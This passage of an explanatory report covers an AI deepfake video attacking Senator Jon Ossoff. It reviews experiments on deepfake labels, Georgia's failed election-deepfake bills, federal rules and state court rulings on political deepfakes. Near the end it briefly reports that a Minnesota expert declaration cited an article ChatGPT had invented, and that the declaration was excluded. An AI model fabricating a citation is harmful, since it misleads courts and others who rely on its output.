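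One explanation is that a warning takes away viewers' only answer to who was driving without replacing it. Spearing and colleagues think warnings might work better when a fake contradicts what a well-known person has said before. That would have helped Ossoff, whose own statements about SNAP contradicted the script, but only among viewers who had heard those statements.

Labels looked more effective in an earlier experiment with videos of Joe Biden, reported in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024). Participants remembered very accurately which statements came from videos labeled as deepfakes, though people who approved of Biden did somewhat worse. But a label also has to keep a fake from influencing viewers, and many of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants were influenced by a video they knew was fake.

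A label's effect also depends on its wording. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images, some labelled and some not. In the first experiment, a label stating that AI had generated the image reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical respondent from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile. A label using the word "manipulated" reduced it by 0.27, roughly twice as much. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and added that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The plain AI label did not detectably change whether people said they would share the post. According to CBS News, the Collins video carried a plain label of this kind.

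Labels seem to reduce the effect of AI-written arguments even less than that of fake evidence. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, participants read AI-written messages about public policy, and 94.6 percent of those who saw an AI label believed it. The messages shifted support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label did not significantly change the size of the shift. This is less worrying than it sounds, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, whereas an AI-generated recording is no evidence of what Ossoff said.

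### How many people have to notice

All these experiments put the label where people would see it, but on phones the caption of the Collins post covered the label. That could affect how many viewers were misled.

Let s be the share of viewers who notice a label. If people who miss the label react as though it weren't there, then:

overall false belief = s × (belief with the label) + (1 − s) × (belief without it)

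In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, false belief was 47.1 percent with a specific warning and 86.5 percent without one. At those rates, if nine in ten viewers noticed a clear label, overall false belief would be 0.9 × 47.1 + 0.1 × 86.5, or about 51 percent. If only one in ten noticed a barely visible label, it would be 0.1 × 47.1 + 0.9 × 86.5, or about 83 percent, which is only about 4 percentage points lower than with no label at all.

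A New York University experiment on political ads suggests a value between these two. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that as many as 37 percent of participants did not recall any mention of AI. If s is 0.63, overall false belief is about 62 percent. This value of s is uncertain because one of the experiment's labels never used the words "artificial intelligence", so people who saw it may have been right to say they recalled no mention of AI.

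This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many people noticed the label on the Collins video. "False belief" here means finding an imaginary official guilty of taking a bribe. The 47.1 percent comes from only 34 people, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 30 to 65 percent. The formula also treats a full-screen warning and a line of small print as equally effective once someone has read them, which probably overstates how well the small print works.

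### The cost to the sponsor

The New York University experiment mainly tested how labels affect the candidate who runs the ad. Scott Brennen and his team showed about a thousand people ads for invented county commission candidates, some Republican, some Democratic and some with no clear party. Each ad carried Michigan's required label, Florida's, or no label. Michigan's label states that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct that did not occur. Florida's states that the video was created in whole or in part with generative AI. Participants then rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the ad's accuracy, and indicated whether they would share or flag it.

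Brennen told Marketplace that the labels hurt the candidates who used AI, but that the effects were "honestly pretty small" (*AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024). The effects appeared when the candidate belonged to the viewer's own party or to no party. People already thought so little of the other party's candidates that a label could hardly lower their opinion.

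Participants rated the attacker and the target about equally when an attack ad had no label. Adding a label significantly lowered the attacker's rating but did not change the target's, which surprised the researchers. If the same happened in Georgia, a more visible label would have made viewers think somewhat less of Collins without improving their opinion of Ossoff.

That penalty should have mattered more to Collins because he posted the video six months before a Republican primary, when the voters he most needed were the ones the experiment suggests would rate him lower. He won the nomination anyway, but that doesn't refute Brennen's finding, since voters' other reasons for choosing a candidate can easily outweigh a small penalty.

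The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation also found a penalty. It made two versions of an ad for a mock mayoral candidate with the same script, one of which used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups watched each version with or without a disclaimer and recorded their reactions from moment to moment. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reported that approval "declined sharply" as soon as the disclaimer appeared, and that trust suffered even when the ad contained no AI material. Political consultants make such ads and have an interest in lighter labeling rules, so their warnings about the harm labels do should be treated with some caution, but the result is consistent with Brennen's.

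Disclaimers in large type reduced trust, but many viewers never noticed small ones. Any campaign that has to use a label therefore has a good reason to make it hard to read, though this doesn't show what the Collins campaign intended.

AI labels may do less harm to ads for ordinary products. The research company MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video ads, and all of them made viewers more aware that AI was involved without hurting any measure of the ad's performance, according to TV Tech's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. Political ads probably differ because they ask people to trust a candidate, and a label about manipulation bears directly on that trust.

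### The audience nobody surveyed

No one measured what viewers of the Collins video believed before or after they saw it. The only person known to have taken it for real is the friend who called Murphy. A pollster could have settled much of the argument over satire by showing the clip to a sample of Georgians that week, with and without the caption covering the label, and asking what they thought Ossoff had said.

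Even such a survey would have differed from how people came across the video on X. Survey participants usually watch to the end because they are paid to, while someone scrolling may see three seconds with the sound off. People on X could also see which account posted the video, the attack in the caption and other users' replies, any of which might have shown them that it was fake. Researchers can no longer easily find out what people see on X. Over the past couple of years they have lost access to large-scale data on what users encounter on social media, according to *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* (2025) from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

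Most experiments also show people a deepfake only once or twice, whereas misinformation often turns up repeatedly on several platforms, as PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* points out. Americans who saw the Pelosi deepfake twice thought less of her than those who saw it once, though they found it no more believable. But if the damage from a deepfake usually fades within a week, as it mostly did in that experiment, the Collins video is unlikely to have changed many votes on its own, because it appeared 51 weeks before Georgians went to the polls.

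## Georgia's failed bills on election deepfakes

Georgia had no law on AI in campaign ads when the Collins campaign posted its video, and it still had none when voters reelected Ossoff a year later. The state House passed three bills on election deepfakes by wide margins, one each in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but the state Senate passed none of them. Republican representatives Brad Thomas and Todd Jones led the effort. Murphy noted in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that both had endorsed Collins for the US Senate.

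### HB 986 and the fake endorsement

The first version of the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 986*, which Thomas introduced in January 2024, would have made it a felony to make or publish a deepfake within 90 days of an election with the intent to deceive voters and influence the result. The penalty would have been one to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. This version had no exception for satire and no provision for labels.

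Sarah Hunt-Blackwell of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Georgia testified that month that the bill was well meant but too broad. According to WABE's *A proposed Georgia deepfake election interference law could return*, she asked for clear disclaimers, exemptions for satire, news outlets and social media platforms, and the removal of the criminal penalties. The amended *House Bill 986* included the disclaimers and exemptions, but it kept the felony and raised the minimum sentence to two years. It applied only to people working for or affiliated with parties, candidates and political committees, not to ordinary voters who shared a fake. It covered a video only if it would look authentic to "a reasonable observer". Capitol Beat's *Georgia House targets deepfakes in political ads* (2024) reported that the House passed this version 148 to 22.

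The Senate Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 18 March 2024, and Jones and Thomas used a deepfake to argue for it. An AI version of Jones, identified on screen as AI, introduced an AI version of Mallory Staples, the director of Georgia's Freedom Caucus, a conservative group. Staples opposed the bill, but her AI version told the committee, "I was wrong about HB 986," according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. An AI version of Colton Moore, a Republican senator who also opposed the bill, then called his own support "proof that miracles do happen" and warned senators that AI could "make any one of you say things you've never said".

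Moore was not in the room. He had already mocked the bill online with an AI image of Nikki Haley, the former presidential candidate, riding a pink rhinoceros through a swamp, The Current's *Bill criminalizing AI use in deceptive election ads advanced by Georgia Senate* (2024) reported. The Collins campaign would use the same technique on Ossoff 20 months later. The committee approved the bill with one dissent, from Steve Gooch, the Senate majority leader. (The Atlanta newspaper counted nine votes in favor and Nover counted eight.)

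The full Senate tabled HB 986 on 26 March, two days before the session ended, according to BillTrack50's *HB986*. Thomas told WABE that the legislature "wasn't quite ready for AI yet". The Georgia Recorder attributed the failure to free speech concerns.

### SB 9, a bill that changed subject

After the session, a Senate study committee chaired by the Republican John Albers recommended a new deepfake law that would cover elections. Albers's Senate Bill 9 originally covered obscene AI images of children, and the Senate passed it 46 to 9 on 4 March 2025. A House committee then replaced the text with an election bill very similar to HB 986. Tong (2025) reported in *Georgia House advances bill targeting deceptive AI in political campaigns* that some cosponsors had not heard about the change. One of them, the Democratic senator Emanuel Jones, said nobody had ever come to him about election deepfakes.

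The new text reduced a first offense to a misdemeanor. The House passed the bill 152 to 12 on 27 March. Georgia Recorder's *Georgia House passes bill to criminalize using AI-generated political ads* (2025) described objections from both parties. Charlice Byrd, a Republican, called the bill "Soviet-style control" that would silence dissent. Jasmine Clark, a Democrat, thought it too weak. She said a well-funded campaign could spend the rest of the year making deceptive material and then stop for 90 days, and she asked how that damage could be undone.

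The Senate had eight days left to accept the House's version. On the last day, 4 April, Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones sent senators home a little after 9 p.m., which surprised many of them, according to Georgia Recorder's *Election rule changes stalled before Georgia lawmakers adjourned* (2025). They had not voted on SB 9. Bills in Georgia carry over to the second year of a two-year term, so SB 9 was still pending when the Collins video appeared in November, and Murphy urged the Senate to pass it. On 28 January 2026, the Senate formally disagreed with the House's text. Homan (2026) reported in early March, in *Election bills face headwinds in the Georgia Senate on Crossover Day*, that the bill could still pass. The Georgia State Senate's *2026 Composite Status* (2026) lists no further action on it by 27 March.

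### The 2026 session

The House tried a third time with SB 594, a bill against impersonating people on social media that the Senate had passed 50 to 1 on 6 March. The House technology committee's version of the Georgia General Assembly's *SB 594* still covered only social media impersonation. The House Rules Committee then added the election provisions, a ban on obscene AI images of children, and longer sentences for many crimes committed with AI. The House passed the amended bill 159 to 6 on 25 March, according to PRIA's *Georgia SB 594*, a bill-tracking page.

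*SB 594* could have made the penalty for the election offense harsher than it looked, because a judge would have had to impose six to twelve months' confinement for any listed misdemeanor committed with AI. The list includes fraudulent election interference but gives the wrong section number for it, and a defense lawyer would surely have raised that error.

The Senate did not vote on the package before the legislature adjourned late on 2 April, the date given in the Judicial Council of Georgia's *Weekly Legislative Report* (2026). BillTrack50's *GA SB594* lists the bill as dead that day. A special session in June produced one major bill, which dealt with QR codes on ballots, according to the Georgia First Amendment Foundation's *Legislative Watch 2026* (2026).

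The table compares the last version of each bill, which is the Senate committee's text of *HB 986* and the House-passed text of *SB 9* and SB 594.

| | HB 986 (2024) | SB 9 (2025) | SB 594 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House vote | 148–22 | 152–12 | 159–6 |
| Window for the crime | 90 days before an election | 90 days | 90 days |
| First offense | Felony: 2 to 5 years, fine up to $50,000 | Misdemeanor | Misdemeanor |
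| Repeat offense | Same as first | Felony: 2 to 5 years, fine up to $50,000 | Same as SB 9 |
| Exemptions | Satire, parody, art, journalism, other protected speech | Same | Same |
| Required label | Sponsor, person impersonated, events may not have occurred, AI used | Same | AI used |
| Minimum label height | 30% of the picture | 30% | 25% |
| Fine for breaking the label rules | At least $10,000 | At least $10,000 | At least $10,000 |
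| Last Senate action | Tabled | Disagreed with House text | None after the House vote |

House votes against the bills fell from 22 to 12 and then to 6. That probably reflects some growing support, but the 2026 package also included penalties for obscene images of children, so legislators could not vote against it without opposing those too.

### Fraud or protected speech

Thomas regarded a deepfake of a candidate as fraud if its maker meant to deceive voters, and he told the House in 2024 that "fraud is not protected speech." He argued that the bills were narrow enough not to restrict satire and memes. Moore's rhinoceros, for instance, would have been allowed even without the satire exemption, since no reasonable observer would take it for a photograph. After the Collins video, Jones made the broader argument to Murphy that voters need to know what a candidate "actually believes".

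The comparison with fraud is incomplete for a reason Ari Cohn had pointed out to Ossoff in 2023. The Georgia bills required an intent to deceive, but a prosecutor would not have had to show that any voter believed the video.

Jenna Leventoff, a lawyer at the national ACLU, told WABE that the First Amendment protects even disinformation, because otherwise someone in government has to be "the arbiter of truth" and could use that power against dissent. This objection is strong against a general ban on false political claims but weaker here, because whether Ossoff spoke certain words has a definite answer. Deciding whether a campaign meant to deceive or to joke is much harder, and the bills offered little guidance. They exempted whatever the First Amendment protects, with satire as one example, so campaigns would have had to guess what a court would consider protected. The bills also required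 a recommendation from the State Election Board before any prosecution, which would have guarded against frivolous cases but given political appointees a say in whose deepfake was treated as a crime.

Hunt-Blackwell asked what would happen if someone made a deepfake before the 90 days began and someone else reposted it during them. Thomas answered that the crime was uploading with intent to deceive. But the bills also covered anyone who "publishes" or "streams" such material, so a campaign worker who reposted an old fake in September could have been at risk of prosecution. Hunt-Blackwell's organization preferred injunctions and civil suits to criminal charges. The amended bills already let the person depicted, or a candidate harmed by the video, ask a court for an injunction.

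The two sides were closest on labels. Hunt-Blackwell considered adding a notice "far less problematic" than removing a video or prosecuting its maker, and Thomas told the House in 2025, "It's not deceptive if you put a label on it," Capitol Beat reported. The experiments on warnings suggest that he was too confident. The required size, 30 percent of the video's height, would at least have made the notice hard to miss. But a label that big would have spoiled many honest parodies, because the satire exemption covered only the crime and not the separate label rules.

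### The two Ossoff ads under the bills

No version of the bills would have made the Collins video a crime, because the campaign posted it 358 days before the general election and 190 days before the primary, outside the 90-day window. Clark had warned about this situation. The campaign would not have needed the satire defense.

The label rules, by contrast, had no window, and they covered any material designed to win someone an election, which fits a campaign's attack video on X. The label on the Collins video said only that AI had made it. That would have failed HB 986 and SB 9, which also required the names of the sponsor and the person impersonated and a warning that the events may not have happened. The wording would have satisfied SB 594, but the label, which reporters called small, was surely shorter than the quarter of the picture's height that the bill required. The campaign would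 therefore probably have faced a fine of at least $10,000 under any of the three bills. All three defined "AI generated media" as material that looks authentic, so the campaign could have argued that no reasonable observer would believe the video, though the fact that Murphy's friend believed it would have been evidence against that.

One clause authorized the state's campaign finance commission to investigate complaints about "a violation of this article within 90 days of an election". A lawyer could read the 90 days as a limit, but the clause begins by overriding any law to the contrary, so it was more likely meant to let the commission act close to an election than to stop it from acting earlier.

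The Senate Leadership Fund released its salon ad on 4 September 2026, 60 days before the election. Every version of the bills set a 90-day window, though Murphy's column had given it as 60 days, and the ad falls within either. The final versions covered the staff of any political committee, which would include a super PAC. A label would have protected the group completely if it met the size and wording rules, but not if it was too small.

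Without that protection, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the salon scenes looked authentic and that the group meant to deceive voters. Salon visits are ordinary, so viewers could more easily mistake one for real footage than a senator's confession that he doesn't care about hungry people. But satirists often mock politicians' vanity, and a court might well have accepted that defense. If it hadn't, whoever published the ad would have faced a felony charge under HB 986, but only a misdemeanor for a first offense under the later bills. The original HB 986 would have been the most dangerous for the group because it exempted neither satire nor labeled ads. With only 60 days left, an injunction would have been more useful to Ossoff than a prosecution.

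Neither bill was in force when the Collins video appeared, since HB 986 had died and SB 9 was waiting in the Senate, but some early coverage implied otherwise. CBS News suggested in November 2025 that the label kept the video within Georgia law, while later reports correctly said that Georgia required no label. The mistake may have come from SB 9, which the House had passed and which would have protected an ad with a proper label. Bill trackers can cause the same confusion. PRIA's *Georgia SB 9* still carries the tag "Passed", although the bill never became law. The Collins campaign could therefore truthfully say that the law permitted its video, at least as far as Georgia statutes on AI in campaigns were concerned, and it could also have left the label off.

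### Public opinion and the plan for 2027

In May 2026 the AJC published a poll in which two-thirds of Georgia Republicans and nearly four in five Democrats thought the government should do more to regulate AI. The question was about AI in general and didn't measure support for jailing campaign workers over deepfakes, but the result suggests that Republican senators could have backed some kind of rule with little risk of losing their own voters. The newspaper reported that lawmakers hadn't passed one because of concerns about free speech, which reporters had also given as the reason for the failure in 2024.

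Jones told the paper that he would try again in 2027 with a bill that sets "clear disclosure standards" for AI-generated political content and defines violations by intent. The earlier bills had both provisions. He did not mention extending the 90-day window before an election, and if the next bill keeps it, a campaign could again post a deepfake a year before an election without committing the crime.

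## Federal rules, other states' laws and the courts

The Collins campaign promised to keep using every method the law permitted, and federal law ruled out very few. Two weeks before the election, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reported that Congress had never passed a law specifically on AI in political ads. Anyone challenging the Ossoff video under federal law had to rely on older rules about impersonation, broadcasting and libel.

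### The ban on speaking for an opponent

The federal rule that most closely fits the deepfake is the Federal Election Campaign Act's ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation", which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces. Federal candidates and their agents may not falsely present themselves as speaking, writing or acting for another candidate on a matter that damages that candidate. A separate clause bars anyone from pretending to act for a candidate in order to raise money.

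In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to make clear that this ban covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The agency received more than 2,000 comments and decided on 19 September 2024 not to write a new rule, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). It instead issued nonbinding guidance, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), which explains that the ban applies whatever technology someone uses, whether AI or a forged signature. The test is whether a person "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for another candidate. The commissioners approved the guidance 5 to 1, and their chairman stressed that it created no new prohibition, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, a notice from the political consultants' trade association,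 AAPC.

The Ossoff video easily meets two parts of the test. Collins was a federal candidate whose staff ran the account, and apparent contempt for hungry people is plainly damaging to a senator. It is harder to show that the campaign misrepresented itself as speaking for Ossoff. In one sense it did, since the video opens with "Hi. It's Sen. Jon Ossoff" and continues in the first person in an imitation of his voice. But the campaign posted it from its own account with an AI label and a caption attacking Ossoff, so anyone who read the caption would have known the video came from his opponents. The campaign could also have denied any intent to deceive by calling the lines satire, as McKoon did.

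A complaint against the actual post would probably have failed, although the argument isn't frivolous. The case would have been much stronger if the campaign had used an account that looked like Ossoff's. The FEC also had only two members in November 2025, and it needs four votes to act.

The ban fits the September 2026 salon ad even less well, because a super PAC is neither a candidate nor a candidate's agent, and the ad did not ask for money in Ossoff's name. Public Citizen acknowledged the law's "narrow reach" and called the rule it wanted a first step.

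The Federal Election Commission is unlikely to write broader rules on AI by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* noted that most commissioners seemed to think they lacked the authority. Two commissioners looked to Congress for such rules. Their *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024) called the commission's guidance "a small piece of the puzzle". It also pointed out that a candidate's campaign is more likely than a rogue actor to obey a labeling rule. The Collins campaign, for example, labeled its video voluntarily.

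### The labeling proposal and the bills in Congress

On 25 July 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, approved a proposal to make stations disclose AI content in political ads, both on air and in their public files on political advertising. The proposal covered radio and television, including cable and satellite, but not the internet, so it would not have affected a post on X. Brendan Carr, who voted against it, became the agency's chairman in January 2025. The proposal had not become a rule by June 2026, when the law firm Wiley told clients in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that federal law did not yet regulate deepfake ads.

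In 2024, the Senate Rules Committee, where Ossoff had given his warning the year before, approved several bills on AI and elections. The most important was Klobuchar's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would have banned materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates. The full Senate did not pass it, and it expired with that Congress in January 2025. Klobuchar reintroduced it that spring, but there was still no federal law on the subject in October 2026.

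Some of the other bills would not have covered the Collins video anyway. The National Conference of State Legislatures described a House bill, the Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act, that set a penalty of up to two years in prison for deceptive AI audio. It applied only to paid political communications, and the Collins campaign seems to have posted its video for free.

### What a television station must air

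If Collins had wanted to show the video on television, federal law might have helped him. Under the Communications Act of 1934, a station may not censor an ad by a legally qualified candidate that includes the candidate's own voice or picture. The short approval message that federal candidates record for their television ads meets that condition. Commercial stations must also give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime. A station would therefore have had to broadcast the video even if its manager knew that Ossoff had never said the words. The Supreme Court decided in 1959 that nobody can sue a station for defamation over a candidate's ad that it had no power to refuse.

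The protection starts only when a candidate qualifies for the ballot, which in Georgia happened in March 2026. A station could therefore probably have refused the video in November 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 it could not have refused the same video from Collins.

Outside groups don't have this protection. A station may reject a super PAC's ad for any reason, and if it runs a defamatory one, the victim can sue the station as well as the sponsor. This gave some force to Ossoff's demand in September 2026 that the salon ad come down. Candidates therefore have more freedom than outside groups to broadcast a deepfake, even though they are more accountable.

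### Suing for defamation

Ossoff could have sued the Collins campaign for defamation under existing law. A public figure has to prove that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact, and did so knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth. This second requirement, which the Supreme Court introduced in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, defeats most politicians' suits. It would have been the easy one to prove here, because the campaign wrote the lines and knew that Ossoff had never spoken them. In a 1991 case about a magazine profile, the Court also accepted that an invented quotation can be defamatory.

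The harder question is whether a reasonable viewer would have taken the video as a statement of fact. If its lines were too absurd to believe, it was parody, and the First Amendment protects parody even when it is cruel. To support his case, Ossoff could have called Murphy's friend, who believed the video, as a witness, and Collins could have called Magerko, who thought the fake was obvious.

Ossoff doesn't appear to have sued. Even a winning suit would have taken longer than the campaign, judges rarely order anyone to remove political speech before a trial, and suing would have drawn more attention to the video. A copyright claim would have failed because photographs taken by the federal government, such as an official Senate portrait, generally aren't copyrighted.

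### What the platforms require

Since November 2023, Google has required election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that makes a real person seem to say or do something they didn't. Meta introduced a similar rule for political ads on Facebook and Instagram in January 2024, and adds a notice to ads when advertisers disclose such content. Both rules apply to paid ads and depend largely on the advertiser's honesty. YouTube, which Google owns, also asks people who upload ordinary videos to disclose realistic synthetic content.

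X bans deceptive synthetic media that is likely to cause harm but allows satire, which leaves the company a lot of discretion. In 2024 Senator Klobuchar complained that Elon Musk, X's owner, had broken this rule by sharing a fake Kamala Harris video, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. FindLaw describes X's moderation under Musk as fairly hands-off. The Collins campaign avoided the more detailed rules at Google and Meta by choosing X, although its label would probably have satisfied those too.

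### How the state laws work

States have been much more active than Congress. In October 2026 Solender, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, counted four states that prohibit certain political deepfakes and 27 more that require some form of disclosure. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts 31 states, but includes laws that courts have blocked, so fewer than 31 states can fully enforce their laws.

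Most of these laws are recent. The number of states with such a law rose from 21 to 28 during 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025). Maryland's took effect on 1 June 2026, and Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* counted it as the 30th. State and Federal Communications (2026), a firm that advises lobbyists, reported new bills from the Vermont and Tennessee legislatures that spring.

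Under a disclosure law, a campaign may run a deepfake if it attaches the required notice. Some states prescribe the notice's wording and font size. Colorado also requires metadata in the file that gives the AI tool and the time of creation. Under a prohibition, a notice that AI made the video is no defense. MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as states with prohibitions. Both types of law usually cover only fakes that would convince a reasonable person.

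In most states, according to Wiley, a candidate shown in a deepfake ad can sue the ad's sponsor to have it taken down, but in Maryland only the state can act. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

Most of the laws also apply only close to an election. The table shows the periods for five of them, including two that courts later struck down.

| Law | When it applies | What a label does |
|---|---|---|
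| Texas | 30 days before an election | No defense |
| Minnesota | 90 days before an election or a party's nominating convention, and once absentee voting starts | An AI notice is no defense |
| California, AB 2839 | 120 days before an election | Permits satire and candidates' deepfakes of themselves |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | From February of an election year to the general election | Permits the deepfake |
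| Colorado | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | Required |

None of these periods would have covered the Collins video, and neither would those in the Georgia bills. Legislators choose short periods partly because a narrow restriction on political speech is easier to defend in court, and partly because a victim with a year to respond needs less help. A few states have no time limit, and a campaign in Collins's position would have had to meet their labeling rules.

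### The California rulings

The main court case began with a fake Kamala Harris campaign ad that Christopher Kohls, who posts videos as Mr Reagan, released on 26 July 2024. In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled the video a parody, but Musk shared it on X without saying so. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it and on 17 September signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). Musk's company X, the video platform Rumble and the Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, later joined the challenge.

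One of the bills, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block deceptive content about candidates, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Judge John Mendez ruled against it because Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post, overrides conflicting state laws. He did not decide whether the bill violated free speech rights. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred the state from enforcing the bill against X and Rumble. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs between January and March 2026. MultiState still listed the law as blocked that summer.

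AB 2839 targeted people who distribute deepfakes. It banned media that showed a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person, and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral chances. Anyone who received such media could sue. Mendez suspended the law in October 2024 and struck it down on 29 August 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025).

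Mendez started from the rule that a law restricting speech because of its content must pass "strict scrutiny", meaning it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. AB 2839 singled out speech about candidates and elections. It also punished fakes that hurt a candidate while allowing those that helped, which he considered viewpoint discrimination.

California argued that election deepfakes resemble fraud and defamation, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. Mendez rejected the comparison with fraud because AB 2839 did not require anyone to have relied on the lie or suffered from it, which was much the same reason Cohn had given in 2023. He rejected the comparison with defamation because the law required only likely harm and let people who had suffered no harm sue.

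Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, citing the robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden voice discouraged New Hampshire Democrats from voting in the 2024 primary. But he thought the state had milder options, including defamation suits, public education and fact-checking. He suggested that a narrower law might cover lies about when and where to vote, or let only the injured candidate sue.

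Mendez's confidence that corrections work seems optimistic given the experiments on warnings and fact-checks. But California had the burden of proof, and he found that the state had offered no substantial evidence that less restrictive measures would fail.

The ruling's treatment of labels matters most for other states. AB 2839 allowed satire that carried a notice, but the required lettering was so large that the notice would have filled the screen on many videos. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He cited an earlier case in which an appeals court rejected a health warning covering 20 percent of an advertisement. That is a bad sign for Georgia's bills, which required labels at least a quarter of the picture's height. Mendez applied strict scrutiny to the labeling rule too, rejecting California's argument that it should face the gentler test courts use for campaign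 finance disclosures.

That reasoning is persuasive for a comedian but less so for a candidate. A campaign already has to state who paid for its ads, and an AI label doesn't spoil an ad meant to inform voters. The case before Mendez involved only humorists, so the ruling leaves some room for a modest label requirement that applies only to campaigns. California has such a rule in a separate law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to state that an ad was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Neither of Mendez's orders affected that law.

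### Would the video have been illegal in California?

Magerko told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution in November 2025 that California "basically has a law" that would make the Ossoff video illegal. He didn't name the law, but AB 2839 is the only one of the three that banned such videos.

AB 2839 would probably have covered the video, which showed a senator saying things he never said and was likely to damage him. The satire exception would not have helped, because it required a notice that the media had been manipulated for satire or parody. The label, as CBS News quoted it, described the video only as AI-generated. The main doubt is whether a reasonable person would have taken the video for authentic, as the law required, since Magerko thought it was an obvious fake.

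The date is a bigger problem for his claim. AB 2839 covered the 120 days before an election, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the video appeared months before that period began. Mendez had also struck the law down ten weeks before Collins posted the video. His injunction protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert, so in theory the state could have used the law against someone else. But any campaign it sued would have cited Mendez's finding that the whole law is unconstitutional.

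Magerko was therefore right about what California's legislators wanted to ban, but wrong about the law as it stood when he spoke. The remaining law, AB 2355, allows committees to publish AI ads if they label them.

### Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana

Hawaii's law seemed easier to defend than California's because it allowed any properly labeled deepfake, whether or not it was satire. The Babylon Bee challenged the law together with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI images of the governor holding a sign that reads "Satire and parody require labels." On 30 January 2026, three days before the law was due to take effect again for the election year, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for them in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

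Park followed Mendez on most points, including the strict test for compulsory labels. She objected that the law punished a mere "risk" of harm to a candidate. She also expected one-sided enforcement, since no candidate will sue over a deepfake that wins votes for them. The state's expert told her that deepfakes spread too fast for rebuttals to work. The plaintiffs' expert replied that the same is true of written lies, and Barari and colleagues had found video no more deceptive than text.

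Both judges also faulted the laws for treating broadcasters more leniently than other speakers. Federal law forbids stations to censor candidates' ads, so a state has good reason to exempt stations, at least for those ads, but the exemption makes the law look discriminatory.

In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the Hawaii ruling as a victory for satire. California exempted satire only if it carried a label, and Mendez rejected that condition. Wiley therefore oversimplified in attributing both defeats to the lack of a satire exemption.

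Minnesota's law has survived so far, mainly because no court has decided whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake without the consent of the person depicted and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. A state or local candidate who breaks it forfeits the nomination or office. Kohls sued in Minnesota too, along with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabeled post of the Harris video.

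Kohls and Franson lost their request for a preliminary injunction on procedural grounds. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, agreed with the trial judge that Kohls had no standing to sue because the law did not cover his videos. By labeling them as parody, he had told viewers not to take them as fact. Franson did have standing, but she had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction and had voted for the law. In March 2026, the two asked the court to rehear the case.

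The decision shows that a label can matter even in a state that bans labeled deepfakes, provided that it makes clear to viewers that the statements aren't real. A notice that only discloses the use of AI doesn't make that clear. In Minnesota, the Collins campaign would have been much safer legally if it had labeled the video "parody" on screen.

In defending its law, the state submitted a declaration from one of its experts, Jeff Hancock, which cited an article that ChatGPT had made up. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, excluded the declaration.

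X separately challenged Minnesota's law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that Provinzino dismissed X's claim that Section 230 overrides the law but did not address its First Amendment claim. She found that X had not shown that the law had injured it. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state asked her to dismiss the amended complaint, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

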